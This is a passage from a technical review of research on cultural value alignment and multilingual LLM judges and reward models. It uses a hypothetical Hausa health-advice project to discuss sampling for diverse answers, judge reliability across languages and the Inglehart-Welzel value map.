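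A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. A person's position on each dimension was the average of their scores. The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words and used GPT-4o to judge which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on.

People's positions varied widely in all five countries, but in English the models were almost all on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues found that 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. They call the models' similarity an algorithmic monoculture, meaning that many different systems produce much the same outcome.

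The 41% figure is less reliable than it looks because the team calculated people's positions without the cases in which they chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. That leaves each American with an average of about three choices per dimension, so few that even people choosing at random would look widely spread. The models' positions cluster more tightly because they are averages over all the relevant prompts. Most default answers also leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so many people were evidently content with them. However, noise in people's choices cannot explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

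The five countries' distributions were also very similar. Dimensions that separate whole societies in the World Values Survey hardly separated these countries, and most disagreement was between people in the same country. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. The Hausa group should therefore expect its own members to want different replies, and no single "Hausa answer" added to each pair would satisfy them all.

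### More randomness and more models

Zhang and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of four-answer sets that contain at least one answer expressing a given value. When they sampled the answers independently, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If every answer has the same chance *p* of expressing the value, coverage for *n* answers is:

$$\text{coverage}(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

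Coverage of 15% with four answers implies that *p* is about 4%. A pair of answers would then include a traditional one about 8% of the time, or in 40 of the Hausa group's 500 pairs. To reach 60% coverage, the group would need about 23 answers to each prompt. The real chance varies by prompt, so these figures are rough.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of each token more random, is not a reliable remedy, because more varied words do not necessarily express more varied values. Zhang and colleagues sampled four GPT-4o replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" at a temperature of one. All four began "Of course!" and three immediately asked what was on the user's mind. Across the temperatures they tried, from zero to one, more randomness did not consistently increase coverage.

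Sampling from several models helps only if the models differ in the relevant way. If each has about a 4% chance of writing a traditional answer, so does a mixture of them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported strong similarity between answers, both within and between models, but the degree of similarity is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison. It treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, yet 20% to 32% of the answer pairs in its data that expressed different ideas also exceeded that level.

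In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in 13 languages. Different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for different people's answers. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language except Basque. These scores reflect wording and topic as well as values, so they support the idea of a monoculture but don't show that the models share a moral outlook.

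### Asking one model for different values

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four together, so it can make each answer differ from the ones before it. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither. One of GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinating user now suggested talking through the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

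To test whether this improves training, the team used about 5,500 prompts from PRISM and three sets of candidate answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one set by independent sampling and another by negatively correlated sampling. The third was PRISM's original set, sampled independently from 21 older models. GPT-4o simulated a labeller with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional answer.

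The researchers tried four ways of teaching that preference to two Llama models: showing ten chosen answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt. GPT-4o then judged how often the adapted model's answer was more traditional than the original model's. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where 50% means no change:

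| Method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples in the prompt | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |

The same judge labelled the answers and graded the results. This would be a flaw in most experiments, but here it rules out disagreement between labeller and grader as the cause of the poor results with independent answers, which leaves the candidate answers themselves as the cause.

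Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. But the paper's claim that the other datasets "fail" is too strong. Training with DPO on independent answers from one model moved Llama 3.1 8B towards self-expression values in 68% of comparisons, and training with GRPO on answers from the 21 models moved it towards survival values in 65%. Gains with the diverse answers were smallest for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured.

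Some of the gain may come from phrases in the diverse answers that explicitly label their values. When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, two of the models trained on these answers to be secular-rational began with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and "From a scientific perspective". A judge looking for secular-rational values could easily reward such phrases. When the team later built its public dataset, it told the model to leave them out.

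### The Community Alignment dataset

That dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers based on their own opinions and explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree, not only what the majority chose.

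Llama 3.3 70B wrote every candidate answer. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was the model's default. Llama also drafted the shared prompts that the team supplied, and was instructed to avoid physical health, emotional health and politics. Annotators could raise those subjects in their own prompts, but the shared prompts, which show disagreement best, leave out most of what the Hausa group cares about.

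The annotators also had to know some English, because the instructions and explanations were in English. In India, 69% of them were men and about four in five had completed a degree or other post-secondary education. The team built smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

### What a small annotator can't add

A small annotator can produce more labels, but it doesn't write the answers. If the Hausa group generates all its answers by independent sampling, its 20,000 further pairs might include 1,600 with a traditional answer. The annotator would judge those 1,600 based on about 40 local labels. If the model never writes Answer C, with its prayer for the child, none of the 20,000 pairs would include it.

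Collecting more labels may also reinforce answers that are already typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research finding that annotators tend to prefer answers to which the base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and that this bias persists as the dataset grows.

The Hausa group might therefore benefit from spending part of its budget on better candidate answers. Negatively correlated sampling costs almost nothing extra because it only needs a different prompt. The group could also name the contrast it cares about, such as respect for elders against a mother's independence, instead of just asking the model for diverse answers. Zhang and colleagues named the value dimension this way when they prepared the answers for their survey.

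### The model still writes the community's side

Even then, the traditional answer would reflect a language model's idea of tradition. In *TALES* (2025), people from different parts of India identified cultural misrepresentations in stories GPT-4 had written about their regions. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) examined the details that models use to make a story fit a nationality and found that some matched known stereotypes. Llama 3.3 70B was among the models tested.

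Offering a caricature can do more harm than leaving an answer out. Suppose the model's "traditional" reply tells the Hausa mother to obey her elders without question. The families may choose answer B over it because B at least treats her as an adult. The annotator would then learn from their label that this community prefers independence to family authority, when its members would have chosen a respectful answer such as A.

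The study's use of GPT-4o to classify answers is a further weakness. GPT-4o classified 80% to 91% of the survey's prepared answers correctly, but the researchers had chosen those answers to be clearly distinct. On 120 pairs from the training experiment, it scored 86% for the traditional dimension and 78% for the survival dimension. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain a rise in coverage from 15% to 60%, but they make smaller differences hard to trust. GPT-4o's instructions also linked survival values to low trust and tolerance, so an answer that was careful about money and welcoming to strangers was hard to classify.

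There is least evidence for languages like Hausa. The survey used English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and almost all the prompts in the training experiment were in English. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote an introduction to an essay about Wikipedia, its English version mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi version stressed free access, accuracy and saving time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that switching between languages might be another way to get diverse answers.

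The Hindi version was also plainer and more repetitive, so the difference may partly reflect weaker writing. Davey and colleagues found a more extreme case in Basque and Japanese, where the smallest Gemma models seemed unusually diverse because much of their output was incoherent. The Hausa group would need speakers to check that its candidates give different advice and aren't just incoherent in different ways.

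Prompting for variety can also change the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, with and without instructions to be original. The strongest instructions made the answers measurably more varied and the most common idea less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The researchers sampled each answer separately, so asking for four contrasting answers at once might work better.

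People can supply answers that the model leaves out. In a pilot with about 200 participants per country, Zhang and colleagues invited anyone who liked none of the answers to describe a better one. The Hausa group could likewise have a health worker write the missing reply, but it would need to match the other answers in length and style. In the data that Davey and colleagues used, people's answers averaged 585 characters and the models' averaged 2,337. If the human reply usually won, an annotator trained on such pairs might learn only that shorter answers are better.

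## Whether small judges can read the local language

A judge can reject the answer the families prefer because it reads Hausa poorly or because it has foreign values, and the group would see the same wrong label either way. More labels about norms might correct the foreign values, but a judge that reads Hausa poorly needs a base model that has learned more Hausa.

The group could separate the two failures by adding pairs that don't involve values. A health worker could copy an accurate answer about the baby's water and change the copy to recommend water after every feed. A judge that understands Hausa should reject the altered copy almost every time, regardless of which views on family authority it favours. The group could also translate the grandmother pair into English and run the judge again. If the judge picks B in both languages, it probably favours B's advice. If it picks A in English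 and B in Hausa, poor reading is a likely cause, although models can also express different values in different languages.

Poor reading can cause bias as well as noise. A judge that can't follow the text may still respond to length, layout or familiar phrasing, and its mistakes can be consistent enough to look like a preference.

### Agreement between languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They had five models decide whether answers to questions from five tasks, covering 25 languages in all, were correct. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so the right verdict was always yes.

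They treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement among several raters exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here *P̄* is the share of pairs of raters that agree, averaged over all the items, and *P̄*ₑ is the share that would agree if each rater picked verdicts at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

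Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, though the values in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. These figures sound worse than they are, because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. On reading comprehension, Cohere's multilingual model Aya Expanse accepted 96.9% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.30. Chance alone would produce about 94% agreement, so its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. The experiment included no bad answers, so it can't show whether a judge would notice one.

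For reading comprehension, Spanish and German verdicts agreed with English ones at 0.30 to 0.61 on a two-rater version of kappa. For mathematics, one model's Telugu and English verdicts had a kappa of only 0.002. Requiring an explanation with each verdict helped a little, raising GPT-4o's kappa for reading comprehension grades from 0.25 to 0.32.

### Near-chance scores in Bodo and Santali

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on four Indian languages with little digital text: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi. But in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one.

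A single question proves little, but the wider results were also poor. The team machine-translated three English preference datasets, checked the translations by hand, and ran two open reward models on 700 test pairs per dataset and language. Across the 24 combinations of model, dataset and language, the models chose the preferred answer 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than chance.

Some of that may come from the datasets, since prompted judges did no better than chance on one of them, HH-RLHF, even in English. The safety dataset gives clearer evidence that language was the problem. When only the language changed, the same reward model separated safe from unsafe answers clearly in English and fairly well in Hindi, but its scores for the two kinds of answer overlapped heavily in Bodo.

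The remedy in Ghosal and colleagues' paper leaves the reward model as it is and places labelled examples in front of the answer to be scored. The examples come from related languages with more text, such as Hindi and Bengali, and a small second model, the retriever, chooses them. To train the retriever, the team took a labelled answer in, say, Bodo and found 25 good and 25 bad answers in Hindi that resembled it. They tried all 625 combinations of one good and one bad example, and noted which one most raised the reward model's score for a good Bodo answer or lowered it for a bad one. The retriever learned to pick examples of that kind. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter reward model on the safety dataset:

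| Language | No examples | Random examples | Examples chosen by the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% | 55.4% | 64.3% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 45.9% | 67.9% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 56.5% | 77.7% |

Across all 24 combinations, average accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.0%. Random examples barely helped, so the choice of examples matters. The retriever also picks separate examples for each of the two answers, so it may be doing part of the judging.

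A judge with 65% accuracy still mislabels about one pair in three. The method also needs 1,000 labelled answers in the target language, twice the Hausa group's budget, and 5,000 in each helper language. Each label takes less work than a comparison because it only marks a single answer as good or bad. But Hausa has no close relative with as much digital text as Hindi has, and Arabic, its best-resourced relative, is only distantly related.

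### Higher scores for languages with less text

M-RewardBench is a benchmark made by translating RewardBench's English answer pairs into 22 more languages, with people checking the translations. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether judges give identical content the same score in every language. Four prompted judges and four reward models scored the rejected answer from each pair.

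The prompted judges' average scores varied by language, from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi on a scale of 1 to 5. The reward models scored answers higher in languages that make up a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The Spearman rank correlation between score and share was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed. GPT-4.1 mini and a newer Qwen model showed the same pattern.

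This matters when a developer uses one cut-off score for every language, as is common in safety filters. With the cut-off at the median score, the share of answers accepted differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One model-written answer to a question about why free speech leads to hate speech accepted the question's premise. The answer scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

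Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. This check misses most of the problem, because acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points even where accuracy was above 95%. The abstract reports pairwise accuracy above 90%, but the judges' averages in the full results range from about 80% to 91%.

The reason is simple if each score is the answer's quality *q* plus a fixed bonus *b* for its language ℓ. When both answers are in the same language, the bonus cancels:

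$$\big(q_A + b_\ell\big) - \big(q_B + b_\ell\big) = q_A - q_B$$

Suppose the two answers about the baby's water have qualities of 1.2 and 0.4, a dangerous answer has a quality of 0.1, and Hausa carries a bonus of 2:

| Use of the score | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing A and B, both in Hausa | A leads by 0.8 | A leads by 0.8 |
| Filtering the dangerous Hausa answer with a cut-off of 1 | 0.1, rejected | 2.1, accepted |
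| Comparing A in English with B in Hausa | A leads by 0.8 | B leads by 1.2 |

Training on a mixture of languages has the same weakness as the last row. If a model is trained by reinforcement learning on these scores, it can gain two points by switching to Hausa without improving its advice. The Hausa group's plan is safer because its annotator would compare two Hausa answers. Confidence weighting depends only on the gap between their scores, so a fixed bonus for Hausa wouldn't affect it.

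The real bonus is not fixed, however. When Zhou and colleagues corrected the scores with one offset per language, the gap in acceptance rates shrank by 60.9% on average, which leaves more than a third of it unexplained. They also scored only rejected answers, so their results can't distinguish a judge that adds a bonus from one that misses the flaws in bad answers. A judge that misses flaws would probably also miss the strengths of good answers, and its scores would bunch together. If the score gap between A and B shrank from 0.8 to 0.2, the predicted preference for A would fall from 69% to 55%, which would make pairwise labels less reliable too.

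The accuracy figures suggest that some bunching occurred. The reward model with the 44-point difference between English and Ukrainian chose the better chat answer 99% of the time in English, 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges score more generously when they are less certain. Languages whose text was harder for the underlying models to predict did receive higher scores. But within a language, less predictable chat answers mostly received lower scores, and scores still differed by language after the researchers controlled for predictability.

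A separate cut-off for each language would help, but the filter would then need a program to identify the language. When the researchers put Hindi requests inside English sentences, the program misidentified 44% of these mixed prompts as English. Under the English cut-off, 75% of the mixed prompts passed instead of the intended 50%. A filter for the Hausa assistant could fail in the same way if families mix Hausa and English in their messages.

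### When the two answers are in different languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise judging by having seven judges choose between the correct answer and a wrong one for 11,478 exam questions in 15 languages. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. In those last two languages, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B performed close to chance in some tests.

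The gap between English and the other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. This result is discouraging for a group whose contested pairs are about family life, although each exam question had a single correct answer.

When one answer was in English and the other was not, most judges leaned towards the English one, despite instructions to ignore the language. The lean was a judge's accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that was right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second would have a lean of 20 points. The lean depended on the judge and on the language of the question. With questions in the other language, Aya Expanse almost always leaned towards English answers, while M-Prometheus, a model trained for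 multilingual judging, almost always leaned away from them.

This seems to contradict the finding that languages with less text receive higher scores, but the experiments differed. Zhou and colleagues scored bad answers one at a time. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several studies that found lower scores for low-resource languages, including Fu and Liu's, which used only correct answers. A judge that reads a language poorly would score bad answers too high and good answers too low, which fits both results. None of these studies tested that explanation.

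Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the bias towards English. For M-Prometheus, the researchers compared each verdict with the two answers' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4. Language still affected the verdicts after they accounted for perplexity, and the effect was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

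### Text that sounds translated

A judge may also favour Hausa that reads like translated English. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by machine-translating texts into another language and back, then having judges choose between each result and the original. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers kept only the verdicts that stayed the same.

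Their measure is the share of those consistent verdicts that favour the machine version. For GPT-4o, this share was low in languages with a lot of text and much higher in low-resource ones. The judge chose the machine version more often when its internal representation was closer to that of English text, and when the wording was easier to predict from an English translation. These correlations don't establish the cause.

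To reduce the bias, the team trained a judge to split its representation of a text into two parts. One part captures the signs of translation, and the verdict depends only on the other. Training penalizes any overlap between them. In one comparison, an ordinary fine-tuned judge favoured the machine version in 24.7% of consistent verdicts, and the new judge did so in 8.3%. On three datasets, the new judge reduced the bias by an average of 80%, 56% and 75% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Hausa was one of ten low-resource languages in the summarization test.

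A lower number is not always better. In one version of the test, both texts were accurate, so a judge that ignored style would choose the machine version about half the time. A score near zero there could mean that the judge had learned to reject translated wording regardless of content. In the other version, the researchers added a factual error to the machine text, so choosing it was a mistake. Some of the "human" texts were also translations, made by people.

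Thousands of labels could teach the Hausa group's assistant to write Hausa that sounds like English. The group's health workers could check for this by marking which of the annotator's preferred answers sound unnatural.

### Larger judges and multilingual judges

Zhang and colleagues also compared their judge with others on M-RewardBench and on MM-Eval, a second multilingual benchmark. The figures show how often each judge chose the better answer:

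| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| M-Prometheus 7B, trained for multilingual judging | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.1% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| mR3, Qwen3 8B trained for multilingual judging | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| The new judge, built on Qwen3 8B | 91.4% | 87.5% |

Larger models did better within each family, but a newer generation made more difference than size. Qwen3 4B beat Qwen2.5 7B on both benchmarks and nearly matched GPT-4o on the first. Training for multilingual judging added a few points at most, except for the new judge, which gained more. These results are encouraging for small annotators in languages such as Greek and Ukrainian, but they are little evidence about Hausa, which M-RewardBench does not cover.

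Larger models and multilingual training did not reliably make verdicts more consistent. Fu and Liu measured consistency with kappa and found no steady trend among Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, was no more consistent than general models. A majority vote of three open models was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten comparisons, but it did not always beat the best.

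*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) uses disagreement between languages to improve a small judge. The judge translates each item into several languages, gives a verdict and a reason in each, and then reconsiders after reviewing them all, for up to three rounds. On a test of commonsense reasoning, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.9% and its kappa from 0.22 to 0.39. On reading comprehension, accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.9%.

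The large models were far more accurate to begin with, scoring 82.8% (GPT-4.1) and 85.5% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) on causal reasoning, compared with 58.6% for the small Qwen model. Fu and Lu report kappas of only 0.18 for both large models, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. If half the answers being judged are correct, a model that is right 83% of the time in each of two languages must give the same verdict in both on at least 66% of items, for a kappa of at least about 0.3.

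Their method suits questions with one right answer, such as facts about breast milk, where consistency across languages is a sensible aim. But communities may reasonably differ on how to speak about a grandmother. On the grandmother pair, a judge might favour A in Hausa and B in English, and reconsidering the two verdicts together could pull the Hausa verdict towards the English one.

### Which languages researchers have checked

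Researchers use "low-resource" for very different languages. A common scheme sorts languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. Zhang and colleagues call classes 0 to 2 low-resource, while others include class 3, which contains Indonesian and Thai. Zhou and colleagues count Greek, Hebrew and Hindi among their "lower-resource" languages, although they class Hindi as high-resource in their own list.

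| Study | Languages tested | Low-resource languages among them |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 23 | None |
| Fu and Liu | 25 | Several, including Swahili and Telugu |
| Ghosal and colleagues | 4 | Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia |
| *Fairness or Fluency?* | 15 | Swahili and Yoruba |
| Zhang and colleagues, bias tests | 30 per dataset | Ten per dataset, including Hausa for summaries |

The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the same unevenness across the field. Of the 650 papers on model judges it found in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, only 33 used a judge to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. In only eight of those 33 were at least half the languages low-resource, even when class 3 languages were counted as low-resource. Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only sub-Saharan African languages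 in any of the 33. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some work.

In 23 of the 33 papers, researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where a check was needed. One team built a judge for five languages but compared its judgments with people's only in English. In three papers, researchers used judges on low-resource languages with no human or reference check. GPT models served as judges in 26 papers and as the only judges in ten.

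The survey advises researchers to validate a judge in each language they use it for, have people evaluate at least a small sample, and record who those people are. It also recommends keeping conventional measures where a reference answer exists and treating knowledge of a language and knowledge of a culture as separate abilities.

The Hausa group could follow most of this advice with little work. The altered answers about feeding need no preference labels, because the health workers already know which version is wrong. If an annotator gets 90 of 100 such pairs right, its true accuracy is probably about 84% to 96%. An annotator that gets 55 right is close to guessing, and labels about grandmothers are unlikely to fix that.

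## How cultural alignment is measured

An annotator that reads Hausa well can still help train an assistant that the families dislike, so the group also needs to test the finished model. Researchers often summarize such tests in a "cultural alignment" score, but they use the phrase for three different abilities.

A model may be able to state facts about a culture, such as who usually helps a Hausa mother with a newborn. It may follow the culture's norms in conversation, as in answer A, which suggests a respectful way to speak to the grandmother. Or it may express the values of people in that culture, which researchers usually test by giving the model survey questions and comparing its answers with those people's answers.

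A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It could correctly report that many Hausa families defer to elders and then write answer B. It could also answer in a survey that greater respect for authority would be good, but still advise the mother to ignore the grandmother. Much of the evidence that language models hold "Western" values comes from survey questions, which do not test a model's knowledge or how it responds to users.

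### Ten questions and two axes

The best-known tool is the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which is based on the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models on it alongside 107 countries and territories.

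The map is based on ten questions. According to the question list *Inglehart's values*, the traditional to secular-rational axis uses five, which cover the importance of God, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn. The other five cover happiness, trust, signing petitions, whether homosexuality is justifiable, and the country's priorities.

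Tao and colleagues turned each answer into a number, subtracted the survey's average and divided by its standard deviation. They then ran principal component analysis on data from about 390,000 survey responses. This method finds the weighted sum of answers on which people differ most, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. After rotating the two sums to make them easier to interpret, the researchers rescaled them to fit the published map:

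$$x = 1.81\sum_i u_i z_i + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\sum_i v_i z_i - 0.01$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the standardized answer to question *i*, and *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are that question's weights on the two axes. A country's point is the average of its people's points. The same formula converts a model's ten answers into a point, and the model's distance from the country is the straight-line distance between the two points.

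A simplified placement with four questions shows the arithmetic. The averages, standard deviations and weights are invented.

| Question | Model's answer | Survey average | Standard deviation | Standardized answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1 never, 10 always) | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 on *x* |
| Can most people be trusted? (0 no, 1 yes) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 on *x* |
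| How important is God? (1 not at all, 10 very) | 4 | 7 | 3 | −1.0 | −0.6 on *y* |
| Would more respect for authority be good? (1 good, 3 bad) | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 on *y* |

The weighted sums are 0.8 and 0.85, which put the model at (1.83, 1.36). A country at (−0.5, −1.5) would be 3.7 units away. If the model had answered 7 instead of 10 on homosexuality, its *x* would have been 0.92, about 0.9 units lower. With all ten questions, a single answer would usually move the model less.

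The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two people, or two models, can be at the same point on the map and still disagree on many questions.

### Where the models landed

Tao and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models they tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, were on the self-expression side and closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models were less consistent on the other axis, where GPT-4o gave fairly secular answers and GPT-4 Turbo gave more traditional ones.

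The prompts told each model to answer as "an average human being", or used one of nine similar phrases. The study therefore found that GPT-4o's answers resemble a Finn's when it is told to answer as an average human. That could reflect the model's own leanings or a poor estimate of how the average person would answer.

Newer models show a similar tilt. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had eight models, including GPT-5, answer 144 survey questions by giving a percentage for each option. They scored how closely these percentages matched people's actual answers in 66 countries, with 1 being a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt. On a question with four ordered options, that difference is about a third of a step per person. It also matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia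 well, and was not especially close to China.

A developer's home country is also a poor guide to whose values a small open model matches. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, the Polish model Bielik 11B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on one question, the importance of God. The models answered as 63 types of people from the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland. No model favoured its home country, and the worst match was between Qwen and the Chinese respondents. Qwen's smaller size may explain part of that result.

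*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, August 2026) is the widest recent test of the map itself. It put the ten questions to 12 models, nine of them small and open, and compared them with 88 countries. Two models refused to answer some questions, so they could not be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell on the self-expression side.

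### How much the positions move

Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how far a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to culture. They asked each question with ten different random seeds, and then with 30 versions of the instructions, which were neutral, friendly or combative in tone. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

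The ratio's numerator is the standard deviation across seeds plus the standard deviation across instructions. Its denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. For example, if a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds and 1.0 across instructions, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25. A ratio above 1 means the combined variation from seeds and instructions is larger than the variation between models.

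The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Survival to self-expression (*x*) | Traditional to secular-rational (*y*) | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0% |
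| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No position | No position | 50% |

Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between some countries. A model can also give very stable answers that resemble no country's. Qwen2.5 3B barely moved, but it is so far towards the secular end that it falls outside the main chart, 4.6 units from the larger model in its family on that axis.

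Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality every time, and AceGPT 7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Safety training may have made models avoid the questions that best separate cultures. Because of the refusals, the map can't show whether training on Arabic text moved AceGPT towards Arab values.

The ratio is a harsh test in one respect, because its "signal" is the difference between models. If every model gave nearly the same answer, and it was unlike Jordanians' answers, the signal would be tiny and the ratio high. The results therefore cast much more doubt on comparisons between individual models than on the tilt they share. Adding the two kinds of noise is also deliberately cautious. In the example above, the usual formula for independent sources of noise gives 1.12 instead of 1.5, which lowers the ratio to 0.93.

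Large models also give unstable answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five of them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 180 survey questions. Changing only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words, often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

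Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of cover letters rewritten to express contrasting values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for a reason before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also significantly changed preferences on three dimensions, some of them different.

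One study revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again showed unequal preferences when forced to choose, but it chose "No preference" every time the scale included that option. This doesn't prove that the original pattern was meaningless, because a neutral option can hide a real preference as well as remove a false one. But a model's supposed values should not depend on whether the scale includes a neutral option.

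### Telling the model which country to represent

If a model's default answers fit a community badly, the easiest remedy is to name the community in the prompt. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a given country, its average distance from those countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

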